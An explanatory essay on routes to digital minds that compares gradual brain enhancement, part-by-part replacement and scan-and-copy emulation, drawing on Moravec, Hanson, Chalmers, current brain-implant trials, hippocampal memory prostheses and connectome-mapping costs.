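# Gradual Enhancement and Radical Replacement as Routes to Digital Minds, and Whether Human Minds Could Compete

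## What gradual enhancement and radical replacement mean

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. Nobody has yet turned a human mind into one, but since the 1980s engineers, philosophers and economists have worked out in some detail how it might happen. They often contrast a gradual route with a radical one. Gradual enhancement improves a mind in small steps that each leave most of it unchanged. Radical replacement substitutes a new architecture for the brain's organisation. The difference matters mainly because of competition. If machines come to think faster and better than humans, people who want to keep up may have to change a great deal, and it is far from clear how much they could change and still be the same people, or human at all.

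Hans Moravec (1989), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, asked in *After Life* whether "you and I, personally" could fully share in the world that superhuman machines would make. He thought a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. So he wanted a process that would give an existing person all the advantages of a machine without loss of personal identity. Genetic engineering would not help people already alive, and the better brains it produced would still consist of neurons, which switch less than a thousand times a second, while the computer components of 1989 switched billions of times a second. Moving a human brain into a robot body would fix the body but leave the brain's limited intelligence unchanged. The remaining option was to move the mind out of the brain. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014)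 similarly concluded in *Mind Uploading* that people would probably have to dispense with their biological core entirely to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems.

The debate began among a small group of people. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) sketched several ways of moving a mind into a machine, and he returned to the subject in his book *Mind Children* (1988), from which he adapted *After Life*. In 1988 Max More and Tom Morrow also started *Extropy*, a magazine for transhumanists, who want to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits. According to *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005), the pair founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and many people first met transhumanist views on its mailing list. The magazine's second issue reviewed *Mind Children*, and several later issues carried articles on uploading, according to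 the index on Reboil's wiki page *Extropy*. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) sharpened the debate by arguing that even a successfully uploaded human would lose out to artificial minds able to redesign themselves. He wrote the text in May 1992 for a talk to the American Library Association. Asbahr (1992) posted it that October as *Hans Moravec's Speech* on Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups, and *Extropy* printed it in March 1993. In *If Uploads Come First*, published in *Extropy* a year later, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) asked what would happen to wages and population if uploaded humans arrived before human-level AI did.

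### Brains, emulations and AI built from scratch

All of these proposals depend on an account of what a brain is. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, describe it as a vast relay from sensation to action. Its units are neurons, cells that pass signals to one another. A neuron collects signals through fibres called dendrites and sends what it extracts onward through a branching fibre called the axon. Neurons connect at synapses, of which a human brain has trillions. One neuron may receive signals from thousands of others and send signals to thousands.

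A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. Researchers have complete connectomes for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and for the adult fruit fly, but not for a mouse or a person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the largest piece of human brain that anyone had imaged in enough detail to see synapses at about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole brain. Proofreaders had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in it.

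Even a perfect connectome would leave a lot out. Neurons differ in their chemistry as well as their wiring, and Jain and Lichtman point out that substances such as dopamine can reconfigure a whole circuit without any change visible under an ordinary microscope. The wiring also changes as a person learns, so building a working mind also requires the update rules, which describe how neurons and their connections change with experience.

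An emulation, or upload, is a digital mind made by modelling a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Zanichelli and colleagues, following a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, distinguish it from a simulation, which only has to match the outputs of the thing it models. An emulation has to produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. It might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

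This distinction rules out one of the proposals from 1986. Moravec suggested that a person might carry a small computer through life, perhaps worn like eyeglasses, which would watch and listen until it could anticipate the wearer's every response. When the wearer died, it would move into a mechanical body and take over. He counted this as a way to transfer a mind. The device would have far more information than a diary contains, perhaps even brainwaves, but it would still be learning to reproduce a person's behaviour from the outside, and nothing in the procedure requires its internal workings to resemble a brain's. Even if friends on the phone mistook it for the person, it would be a simulation on the stricter definition.

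Hanson compared making an upload to porting software, or moving an existing program to a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows a program's language can port it without understanding how it works. Similarly, the makers of an upload would need good models of small brain parts, such as synapses and cells, and a record of how those parts fit together in one particular brain, but they would not need a theory of intelligence. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares that record to the weights of an artificial neural network, the numbers that hold what the network has learned.

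De novo AI is AI that people design or train without copying any particular brain. In 1994, Hanson pictured programmers writing it by hand. Developers now mostly train it on data. Although they call their systems neural networks, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (State of Brain Emulation Report, 2025) describes modern AI architectures as fundamentally different from models of brains. A chatbot is de novo AI even if developers trained it entirely on human writing, because nobody copied a brain to make it.

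Most people who take uploading seriously rely on functionalism to argue that a computer running an emulation could have a mind. Functionalism is the view that a mind depends on what its parts do, not on what they are made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses pain to explain it. Bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a wish for the feeling to stop, and some wincing or moaning. For a functionalist, any state that plays this role is pain. In humans the state may be a certain kind of nerve activity. In an android it could be a state of the circuits, and the android would be in pain too. The rival identity theory holds that each type of mental state is a type of neural state, which seems to imply that a creature without a brain like ours could not share our sensations.

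Philosophers split along similar lines about consciousness, the fact that there is something it is like to see or to feel pain. Chalmers calls the two camps biological and functionalist. He leans towards the functionalists because nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness or how silicon could, and no one has found a difference in principle between them. This argument shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle the question, because people know from their own case that brains produce consciousness and have no comparable evidence about computers.

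### Three choices inside one phrase

The distinction between "gradual" and "radical" covers separate choices about material, pace and design, which are easy to confuse. A draft *FAQ* that circulated on the Extropians' mailing list in 1998 describes a posthuman, meaning a successor that is no longer merely human, as either "completely synthetic" or the result of "many partial augmentations" to a biological human. The first phrase describes a material and the second describes a process, so the two can overlap. Someone who kept adding augmentations for long enough might well end up completely synthetic.

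The choice of material is between living cells and a computer, with mixtures of the two along the way.

A route is step by step if there is a working mind at every stage, only slightly different from the one before, however long the process takes. Chalmers allows that a gradual upload might take years or only hours. Scan-and-copy, which means recording a whole brain's structure and then starting an emulation built from the record, could involve years of laboratory work and would still be sudden in this sense, because at no point would a mind run partly in cells and partly in a computer.

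Design is whether the mind keeps the brain's organisation, meaning the same kinds of parts with the same connections and update rules. A mind that keeps it is biologically based, whether it is a living brain or a close emulation on a computer. A mind can also have a new design in biological material, as Moravec's genetically engineered superhumans would have had.

| Case | Material | Pace | Design |
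|---|---|---|---|
| Brain implant | Cells plus a device | Step by step | The brain's |
| Part-by-part replacement | Cells at the start, computer at the end | Step by step | The brain's |
| Scan-and-copy | Computer | All at once | The brain's |
| Redesigned upload | Computer | Either | New |
| De novo AI | Computer | None, since no person makes the move | New |

One person could pass through several rows of the table. In Chalmers's scanning route, for example, people load a scanned brain into a computer and then enhance the result, which is scan-and-copy followed by some redesign. Nobody becomes a de novo AI by any of these methods, but the table includes it because the other four would be competing with it.

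The scan-and-copy row is the most likely to surprise readers, because the procedure looks radical but would keep the mind's existing architecture. Moravec offered it almost as a joke in 1986, describing a scan done "in one fell swoop" and a new you made while you wait. If the scan were good enough, the mind in the computer would have the original person's memories, habits and trouble with mental arithmetic. Many people would still refuse the procedure, objecting that it makes a copy and leaves the original to die. That objection is about personal identity, and it would apply just as strongly to a copy made of cells.

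*Pigs in Cyberspace* has the clearest case of a slow route that ends in a new design. Moravec uses the words "bit by bit" twice, for two different processes. In the first, electronic equivalents gradually replace the parts of a failing brain, and the person's thoughts continue as before. This changes the mind's material but keeps its design. Later, under economic pressure, the upload drops its body simulation (the simulated body and surroundings that a human mind needs in order to function) and the parts of its mind that interpret the senses. It then begins to replace its inner mental processes with programs it buys from AIs. This second process changes the design but not the material. Moravec wrote that the resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

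A route can change both material and design gradually. In 1986 Moravec retold the plot of Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, in which an old woman with advancing senility writes computer routines to replace her abilities as she loses them, hoping to finish before she dies. The routines are new programs that do the same job, not copies of her neurons, so each small step takes her further from the brain's organisation.

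"Gradual enhancement" describes the size of the steps, and "radical replacement" describes how far a mind ends up from where it began, whether in one step or many, so the two are not opposites. Functionalism is the view that a change of material need not matter as long as the parts keep doing what they did. But a redesign changes what the parts do, so functionalists have as much reason as anyone to ask whether the old mind is still there.

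How much reorganisation counts as a new design depends partly on the level at which one looks. Moravec noted that an optimizing compiler, a tool that rewrites programs to run faster, can alter a program beyond recognition without changing its results, and he thought a person would survive such treatment intact. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, a mind rewritten like that might no longer be an emulation at the level of neurons but still be one at a coarser level. They also say that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, so the right level is an open question.

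Other edits change behaviour on purpose, and these blur the line between enhancement and replacement for a different reason, which is that small changes can add up. Moravec expected that one of an upload's first edits would be to delay boredom so that it could work on longer problems. That changes one trait and leaves the rest of the mind alone. Next the upload would add memory, then skills and recollections from other people wherever theirs were better. In the long run, he wrote, you would remember mostly other people's experiences. By then little of the original mind would be left, though no single edit need have replaced it.

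## Enhancing a living brain and replacing it part by part

The gradual route that changes the brain least is to keep using neurons but grow better ones. Moravec pictured engineers designing successive generations of people much as they design aeroplanes, using mathematics, computer simulations and experiments. These people might have better brains, and metabolisms that let them live comfortably in space.

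Moravec thought that being made of protein would still limit genetically engineered superhumans. Protein is stable only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure, radiation easily damages it, and engineers can't make many useful components out of it. He also doubted that anyone could ever make neurons nearly as fast as electronics. He expected biotechnology and ordinary engineering to merge eventually, so that robot builders could use any material, including living tissue where it worked best. Compared with these robots, a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot", because its designers would have limited themselves to what cells can build from DNA instructions.

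This seems right as a claim about ultimate limits. But the comparison of switching speeds is weaker evidence than it appears, because slow parts can do a lot of computing if enough of them work at once. By Moravec's own estimate, a brain did about 10,000 times as much computing as a Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer, even though computer components switched about a million times faster than neurons. Genetic engineers might well find ways to add neurons or wire them better, but they couldn't do much to speed up a single train of thought, because each step has to wait for neurons to fire. Each improved generation would also take about twenty years to grow up.

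In *Could You Merge With AI?*, the philosophers Turner and Schneider (2020) provisionally recommend biological enhancement over implants that replace brain tissue, partly because they doubt that a person would survive the replacement.

### Reading from a living brain and writing to it

A brain-computer interface connects the brain directly to an electronic device. Elon Musk founded Neuralink to build one, and Turner and Schneider quote his view that people could avoid being made obsolete by AI through "some sort of merger of biological intelligence and machine intelligence". The implants of late 2026 are far from such a merger. They are mostly experimental medical devices for people who can't move or speak, and only hundreds of people have received one, according to Swetlitz, Rai and Tong in *What makes brain implants more than just a sci-fi fantasy*.

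Electrodes read from a brain by picking up spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. Software called a decoder learns which patterns of spikes go with which intention. Most leading devices read from the motor cortex, which controls movement. When the user tries to move a paralysed hand, the decoder moves a cursor.

Writing to the nervous system means passing current into tissue. Cochlear implants have done this since the 1960s, although they connect to the auditory nerve rather than the brain. With 16 to 22 electrodes, many recipients can follow everyday speech without lip-reading (Sotala and Valpola, *Coalescing Minds*, 2012). Encouragingly, the brain evidently learns to manage with a far poorer signal than a healthy ear supplies. Deep brain stimulation, which reduces the tremors of Parkinson's disease, is cruder still and delivers electrical pulses to a target area.

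The number of electrodes varies widely between devices. NEO, from the Shanghai company Neuracle, has eight, which rest on the membrane around the brain, according to IBTimes UK's *China Beats Elon Musk*. NEO controls a glove that helps people with spinal injuries grasp things. The Connexus implant, from the Texas company Paradromics, has more than 400 electrodes. Neuralink's N1 has 1,024, spread over 64 flexible threads that a surgical robot inserts into the motor cortex, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*.

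Placing electrodes inside brain tissue gives a better signal, but more can go wrong. In 2024 several threads slipped out of the brain of Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first participant, and he lost control of his cursor until the company rewrote its decoding software. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* puts the share of working electrodes at 10 to 15 percent for Arbaugh and 39 percent for the second participant. Neuralink made changes after the threads slipped, and the signal improved in 18 of the 20 participants who followed Arbaugh, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026).

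The companies' trials were at very different stages by the end of 2026. China's regulator approved NEO in March, after 36 procedures, making it the first invasive interface that any country had cleared for sale (Qazinform, *China greenlights world's first invasive brain implant*). In July, a paralysed patient in Shanghai became the first person to receive one commercially (China Daily, *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients*, 2026). In the United States, Neuralink announced on 25 November that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would allow a "pivotal" trial, the large study the FDA requires before a company can sell a device. It will enrol people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's earlier work (Engadget, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*,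 2026).

Paradromics is at an earlier stage. Surgeons gave its first trial participant, a 68-year-old woman in Michigan, a Connexus implant in June. Paradromics (2026) announced that by September she was choosing her own words and talking to her grandchildren by phone through a computer voice. The company plans to enrol ten people, according to Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant*.

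Synchron's brain implant, the Stentrode, is a mesh tube that doctors guide through the jugular vein until it rests over the motor cortex, so they don't have to operate on the brain. Ten people used the first version to send messages, browse the web and shop. In November, Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026) reported that the company had paused trials of the second version because of a fault in the lead that carries signals out of the implant.

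Engineers measure cursor control in bits per second, which combines how quickly and how accurately a user selects targets on a screen. In a 2017 Stanford study, the best of three participants reached 3.7. Neuralink's record in October 2026 was 11.32, up from 10.39, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). The comparison is loose because laboratories use different tasks, but the best result has roughly tripled in nine years. Neuralink says an able-bodied person using a mouse reaches 8 to 10.

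Typing and speech have improved too. In Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026), one participant typed 22 words a minute by attempting finger movements, with errors in 1.6 percent of words. A language model tidied the output. According to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026), Neuralink has reported 40 words a minute for typing, and a speech prototype reached 75. The speech rate is perhaps half the pace of ordinary conversation.

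Paradromics' *Clinical Study* reports a much higher rate, more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. But the company took those measurements over ten months after implantation, and its first trial participant received her device in June 2026, too recently for the measurements to be hers. The figure describes how much information the hardware can carry, not how fast a patient can use it.

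These results matter a great deal to someone who cannot move or speak, but they offer healthy people almost no enhancement so far, because a hand and a mouse already do the same job without surgery. Musk expects the output to be much faster than the fastest human speech or typing within a few years. Even if he is right, faster output wouldn't make the brain think any faster. Neuralink has also tested a way to call up Grok, the AI system from another of Musk's companies, by thought alone, but the extra intelligence is in Grok, just as it is for someone who types to it.

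Another problem with reading the brain's signals is that they drift as electrodes shift and the state of the body changes, so a decoder gradually stops working. Neuralink's participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating. A new system, which the company trained on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, cut this to about 10 minutes a week for some of them, and in one experiment a decoder still worked about 20 months after its last calibration. Even 10 minutes a week would be a serious problem for a device that replaced part of someone's brain, which could hardly stop each week to be recalibrated.

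### Devices that stand in for tissue

A hippocampal memory prosthesis is meant to do some of the work of brain tissue. The hippocampus is a structure deep in the brain that forms new memories, and part of its work consists of passing signals from a region called CA3 to another called CA1. The neural engineer Theodore Berger and his colleagues built a model that takes the spikes of CA3 neurons as input and predicts the spikes of CA1 neurons. *Memory Prosthesis* lists the parts of the model, which fit into one line for each CA1 neuron:

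w(t) = u(t) + a(t) + ε(t), with a spike whenever w(t) ≥ θ

Here u is the effect of the incoming spikes, a is the after-effect of the neuron's own recent spikes, ε is random noise, and θ is the threshold that the total, w, must reach for the neuron to fire. The researchers fit u and a to recordings. The model only has to capture how one region transforms the other's signals, and it does not depend on what a memory is about.

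In rats that had learned a short-term memory task, the researchers chemically damaged the link between CA3 and CA1 and bridged the gap with a chip running the model. After the damage, the rats succeeded less than half the time without the chip and more than 90 percent of the time with it. Of all the experiments on memory prostheses, this one comes closest to replacing part of a brain, because the device took over the function of a broken connection.

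The participants in the human trials had epilepsy, and doctors had already put electrodes in their brains to find where the seizures began. In the first trial, with eight patients, the model ran in real time and stimulated CA1 with the pattern it predicted for successful memory. Memory improved by about 35 percent, according to *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, and random stimulation of equal strength and frequency did significantly worse. This suggests that the pattern mattered and that the patients weren't just responding to current.

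Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tried a more specific approach with 14 patients, looking for a separate code for each of five kinds of picture (animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles). They recorded each patient's neurons during 150 trials of a picture-matching task, then used the recordings to compute a fixed four-second pattern for each category, removing whatever the categories had in common. Later they played a category's pattern back into the hippocampus while the patient looked at a picture from that category, and afterwards tested whether the patient recognised the picture among new ones.

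Memory changed significantly in 22.4 percent of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, memory changed significantly in 37.9 percent of combinations, and improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one, but this group had at most six people. Roeder and colleagues acknowledge that their codes had low accuracy. The implant cannot yet replace a hippocampus, because it sometimes made memory worse and every patient still relied mostly on their own hippocampus.

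The replacement parts could also be living tissue. The biologist Jean Hébert has proposed replacing an ageing neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, with young lab-grown tissue, one small piece at a time. In 2024 the American health research agency ARPA-H hired him to pursue the idea. A new piece would lack the old one's connections and memories, so the surrounding cortex would have to take over a function before surgeons removed the area that performed it, and then train the new tissue. There is some evidence that the takeover can happen. In patients with slow-growing brain tumours, for example, language sometimes moves to neighbouring areas. Nobody has shown the whole cycle in a person, let alone repeated it across the cortex. Swetlitz and colleagues describe a more modest use of living cells by the company Science Corp., which is working on a layer of neurons that would connect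 an implant to the brain in place of wires.

Sotala and Valpola instead propose moving the brain's functions into an exocortex, a prosthetic extension that would connect to the brain as seamlessly as the brain's own parts connect to each other. As the original cortex aged and failed, the exocortex would take over more and more of its functions, until the person existed entirely in the device and could move to other hardware.

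Their proposal rests on three assumptions. The first is that the whole cortex uses variations of one basic algorithm, so engineers wouldn't have to invent hundreds of kinds of artificial cortex. The evidence for this is fairly good. When surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes into the hearing area of young animals, that area developed visual representations. Adults who receive camera images as touches on the tongue eventually experience them as something like sight. Mice with an added gene for a third light-sensitive pigment can learn to use the extra colour information.

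The second assumption is that researchers understand how cortical areas combine into one mind. Sotala and Valpola rely on a theory called biased competition. Each area has several possible interpretations of its input, and signals from other areas favour one of them, until most of the cortex represents the same thing. They think an exocortex that followed the same rule, and had enough connections to influence the outcome, should join in this process. Each side would first have to learn what the other's signals meant, which they expect to take at least days, and more likely months or years.

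The third assumption, that the cortex can move information between areas, has the weakest support. The paper points out that the brain first stores long-term memories in the hippocampus and gradually consolidates them in the cortex, without the person noticing. But that pathway evolved for this purpose, so it doesn't show that the cortex will copy a memory already settled in one patch into a neighbouring device before the patch dies. One of the paper's own examples is discouraging. Adults with damage to the area that handles colour can lose colour vision permanently, because the rest of the cortex has already specialised.

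An exocortex would also need far more connections to the brain than current implants provide. The two halves of the brain communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, and Sotala and Valpola think an exocortex would need a broadly similar number, probably millions at least. A 2006 experiment used 96 electrodes, and in 2024 Neuralink began implanting 1,024, about a tenfold increase in 18 years. At that rate, reaching a million connections would take roughly another fifty years. The field has far more money now, so progress could be faster, but an exocortex would still require more than an incremental improvement on existing implants.

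Even a complete exocortex would leave out the parts of the brain that aren't cortex. Sotala and Valpola admit this and say that someone who had moved mostly into the device would be a partial upload. It is also unclear whether the result would be an emulation, because the device would learn to do the old neurons' job by working next to them, without anyone recording and modelling them. This is a bit like the computer in Moravec's eyeglasses, except that the exocortex would learn from signals inside the brain and help to produce them.

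### Moravec's surgery, layer by layer

Moravec's own procedure, described in *After Life*, begins without waiting for a device to learn from the brain. The patient lies awake with the skull open while a robot surgeon rests a hand packed with microscopic instruments on the brain. Next to them is a computer powerful enough to run a human mind, but it has no program yet.

The hand begins by scanning the first few millimetres of tissue. Magnetic resonance measurements build a three-dimensional chemical map, and arrays of antennas pick up the pulses passing between neurons. The surgeon needs the structure and activity of every relevant cell, from living tissue, without harming it. No existing instrument comes close to providing this. The N1 samples one small area at 1,024 points, while a single cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, and researchers can trace its wiring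 only in preserved, sliced tissue. Many of the signals that reach the top layer also come from below, and the hand would have to read all of them before it could reach the deeper tissue.

The surgeon then writes a program that behaves like the scanned layer, drawing on what Moravec calls a "comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture". The procedure depends heavily on that understanding, because a map and a few minutes of recorded pulses would show what the neurons are doing now but not how the synapses will change over the next month. Those changes depend on update rules that would have to come from earlier research. If the rules were slightly wrong, the program might run perfectly during the operation and still learn badly afterwards.

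Now the program receives copies of the inputs that reach the real tissue, and a screen highlights any differences between its outputs and the tissue's. The surgeon adjusts the program until the match is nearly perfect. The program can't match every spike, because a real neuron doesn't always respond the same way to the same input. A sensible standard would be that, given the same recent history, the model neuron has the same chance of firing at each moment as the real one. Researchers tested the hippocampal model in much this way, by fitting it to part of their data and comparing its predicted spikes with those in the rest.

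But a match covers only the inputs that occurred during the test. A patient on an operating table probably won't speak a second language, lose an argument or run into an old school friend, so a program could match the tissue throughout the test and still fail the first time one of these things happened. The surgeon could feed artificial inputs to both, but there are far too many possible patterns to try them all.

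Then the patient gets a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes replace the tissue's signals to the rest of the brain with the program's. If the patient presses and releases the button several times and notices no difference, the program passes. This tests the replacement inside a working mind before any tissue is removed.

Replacing part of a living brain would require much finer control than electrodes now offer. Roeder and colleagues computed their stimulation for each electrode channel, not for each neuron, and left at least 50 milliseconds between pulses on a channel. A true substitute would have to stimulate the right neurons individually and at their natural speed. It would also have to release chemicals such as dopamine, which electric current alone wouldn't supply.

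The patient may not be a reliable judge either. Some people who become paralysed after a stroke sincerely deny that anything is wrong, because the damage has also affected their ability to notice. A bad copy of a layer needed for noticing faults could go undetected in the same way. A quick press of the button also can't test memory. Roeder and colleagues found the few seconds of their picture-matching task too short for that, so they added a later recognition test. To find out whether a simulated layer stores memories properly, the patient would have to hold the button down for days, live an ordinary life and then take a test.

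Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent. The old tissue still receives signals and reacts to them, but nothing uses its output. In Moravec's account, the surgeon removes it immediately. A more cautious surgeon might leave it in place for several months and then compare what the tissue and the program had each learned. But the comparison would be hard to interpret, since the tissue might learn differently simply because its output no longer had any effect.

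In Moravec's account, tiny manipulators cut the cells loose and suction carries them away, but he doesn't discuss two problems with removing the brain in layers. Many neurons deep in the cortex have dendrites that reach almost to the surface, so removing the top layer would cut off parts of cells that the patient still needed, and the surgeon would have to simulate those parts. The arteries that feed the cortex also run over its surface before they turn inward, so the surgeon would have to keep blood flowing to the tissue below.

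The hand then sinks a fraction of a millimetre and starts again. At half a millimetre per step, ten centimetres of brain would make about 200 layers. Suppose, for illustration, that each simulated layer preserves 99 percent of whatever matters, and that the losses multiply. After 200 layers, about 13 percent (0.99^200) would be left. At 99.9 percent per layer, about 82 percent would be left. A match that looks excellent for one layer might therefore not be good enough for a whole brain.

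Nobody knows whether errors would multiply like this. Brains already tolerate noise and dying cells, and the remaining tissue might adapt to small faults in the simulated part, although less of it would be left to help after each step. Much depends on the kind of error. Random errors in different neurons would partly cancel out, but a wrong update rule would affect every layer and push the whole mind in the same direction. The surgeon might never notice this in the comparisons, because each new layer would be responding to signals from layers that were already simulated, and no complete original would be left to check against.

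Time is a further difficulty. Moravec's patient goes through the procedure in one operation without losing a train of thought. Allowing a month for each of 200 layers, to catch slow failures of learning, would stretch it to almost 17 years. Turner and Schneider imagine a product called "Merge" that moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years, which would allow about nine days per layer.

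At the end, the surgeon lifts a hand out of the brainstem, and the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of darkness, the program wakes in a robot body. Even a perfect match at every step wouldn't settle whether the patient had survived.

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec instead described people replacing grey matter only as it began to fail, using electronics similar to those that already linked their brains to artificial bodies. That avoids cutting into healthy tissue and spreads the work over years. But it creates a problem for the comparison test, because a device that matched failing tissue would reproduce the failure. Its makers would need a record of how the tissue had worked when it was healthy, or a good theory of what it was supposed to do.

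### What current implants say about replacement

Implants support some of what these proposals assume. Brains are quite good at accepting electronic connections. According to Tesla Mag, Neuralink's participants start by trying to move a hand, but within minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want. The memory trials also provide evidence about causes, which recordings can't. *Decoding Naturalistic Episodic Memory with Artificial Intelligence and Brain‐Machine Interface* points out that a pattern that appears whenever someone forms a memory might accompany the memory without causing it. Researchers have to change the pattern and see whether memory changes too. In the human trials memory sometimes did change, even though the pattern came from a model.

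Assisting a brain region is much easier than replacing it. An assisting device can be wrong quite often because the living tissue keeps working, but a replacement has no such backup. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* similarly argues that a true prosthesis must replace the output of the hippocampus and related memory areas, not just route signals around the damage. The rat experiment partly met that standard, for one connection and one task. In people, the obvious next test would be Moravec's button, in which researchers would silence a small region for a while, let a model supply its output and see what the person can still do. Epilepsy surgery might provide an opportunity, since surgeons sometimes remove a hippocampus anyway and could record from it first.

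The companies with the most money are not working towards that test. With Neuralink's newest cursor, the decoder works out which target the user wants and the cursor jumps there, rather than gliding across the screen as if moved by hand. This is a better product because it no longer copies what the body used to do. A replacement for brain tissue would have to copy the original closely, including the parts that no customer would miss for months.

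## Scanning a whole brain and rebuilding it in a computer

Scan-and-copy avoids most of the problems of Moravec's surgery by starting with a dead brain. A preserved brain holds still and needs no blood supply, and technicians can cut it as thinly as they like. But the scan destroys the brain, so they get only one chance to record everything that matters, and they can't observe how its neurons behaved when it was alive.

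Technicians first use chemicals to fix the tissue's structure in place. They then cut the brain into sections a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each one with an electron microscope, in enough detail to make out single synapses. An alternative, expansion microscopy, uses a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies to swell the tissue to up to twenty times its normal size. Light microscopes can't normally resolve anything much smaller than 200 nanometres, but in tissue stretched twentyfold they can pick out structures of about 10 nanometres. They can also show coloured labels on particular proteins, whereas electron microscopes produce only greyscale images.

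Next, software follows each neuron from image to image. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two separate ones, and people must find and correct these errors. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 State of Brain Emulation Report, expects software to take over most of this work soon. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER already reduces the human work about eightyfold. The nonprofit E11 Bio is tagging each neuron with its own combination of proteins so that software can recognise the same cell in different images.

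That produces a wiring diagram, which modellers still have to turn into something that runs. They give each cell an equation. A common simple choice is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R·I(t), with a spike and a reset whenever V ≥ θ

Here V is the voltage across the cell's membrane and V₀ is its resting value. I is the current arriving through the synapses, R is the membrane's resistance, τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away, and θ is the voltage at which the neuron fires. The model also needs a strength for each synapse and a sign for whether it excites or inhibits. More detailed models divide the neuron into compartments and track the channels that let charged particles through. Modellers adjust these numbers until the digital neurons behave like real ones, then connect the model to a body simulation and start it.

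The table shows how the task grows from one species to the next, using figures from Schons and from Zanichelli and colleagues. An exabyte is a million terabytes, and a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes.

| Species | Neurons | Image data at 10 nanometres | Wiring mapped so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | 4–12 terabytes | Complete, in about ten animals |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | About 80 terabytes | Complete adult brains |
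| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 exabyte | One cubic millimetre, mostly without proofreading |
| Human | About 86 billion | 2–2.8 zettabytes | One cubic millimetre, mostly without proofreading |

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, in 1986, to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But even at $100 each, mapping every neuron in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To map a human connectome for $1 billion, the cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron, and in rodents proofreading alone still costs about $1,000 per neuron.

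If software takes over the proofreading, Schons expects the first mouse connectome to cost a few hundred million dollars and the first human one about $100 billion. A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong also puts a human scan by electron microscopy at around $100 billion, but gives about $4 billion as a possible cost with expansion microscopy. The lower figure is more of a target than a price, because it assumes that very fast microscopes can be combined with a tissue preparation that has so far produced its detailed images on much slower ones. At the slower speed, one microscope would need about 900,000 years to scan a human brain, instead of 16,000. X-rays from a particle accelerator might be faster still. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* cites an estimate of about one year for a whole human brain, although X-ray microscopes have resolved single synapses only under special laboratory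 conditions.

### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a lack of data limits brain models more fundamentally than a lack of computing power. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, far more than a worm has, but there is still no complete emulation of a worm. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons at 1/120 of natural speed. They had no human connectome, so they estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. MRI can't show individual synapses, so the model contained very little of what that author had learned.

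Even an accurate wiring diagram can fail to predict how neurons affect one another. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to activate neurons in a worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, and the signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 small signalling proteins called neuropeptides, which a wiring diagram leaves out.

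Recordings from living brains could fill some of these gaps, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while telling single cells apart. The best recordings cover about half of a worm's neurons, about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain, and one million of a mouse's 70 million neurons. Most of these recordings are also too slow to catch individual spikes. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one young zebrafish and then scanned the same fish's brain, which is the kind of paired data modellers most need.

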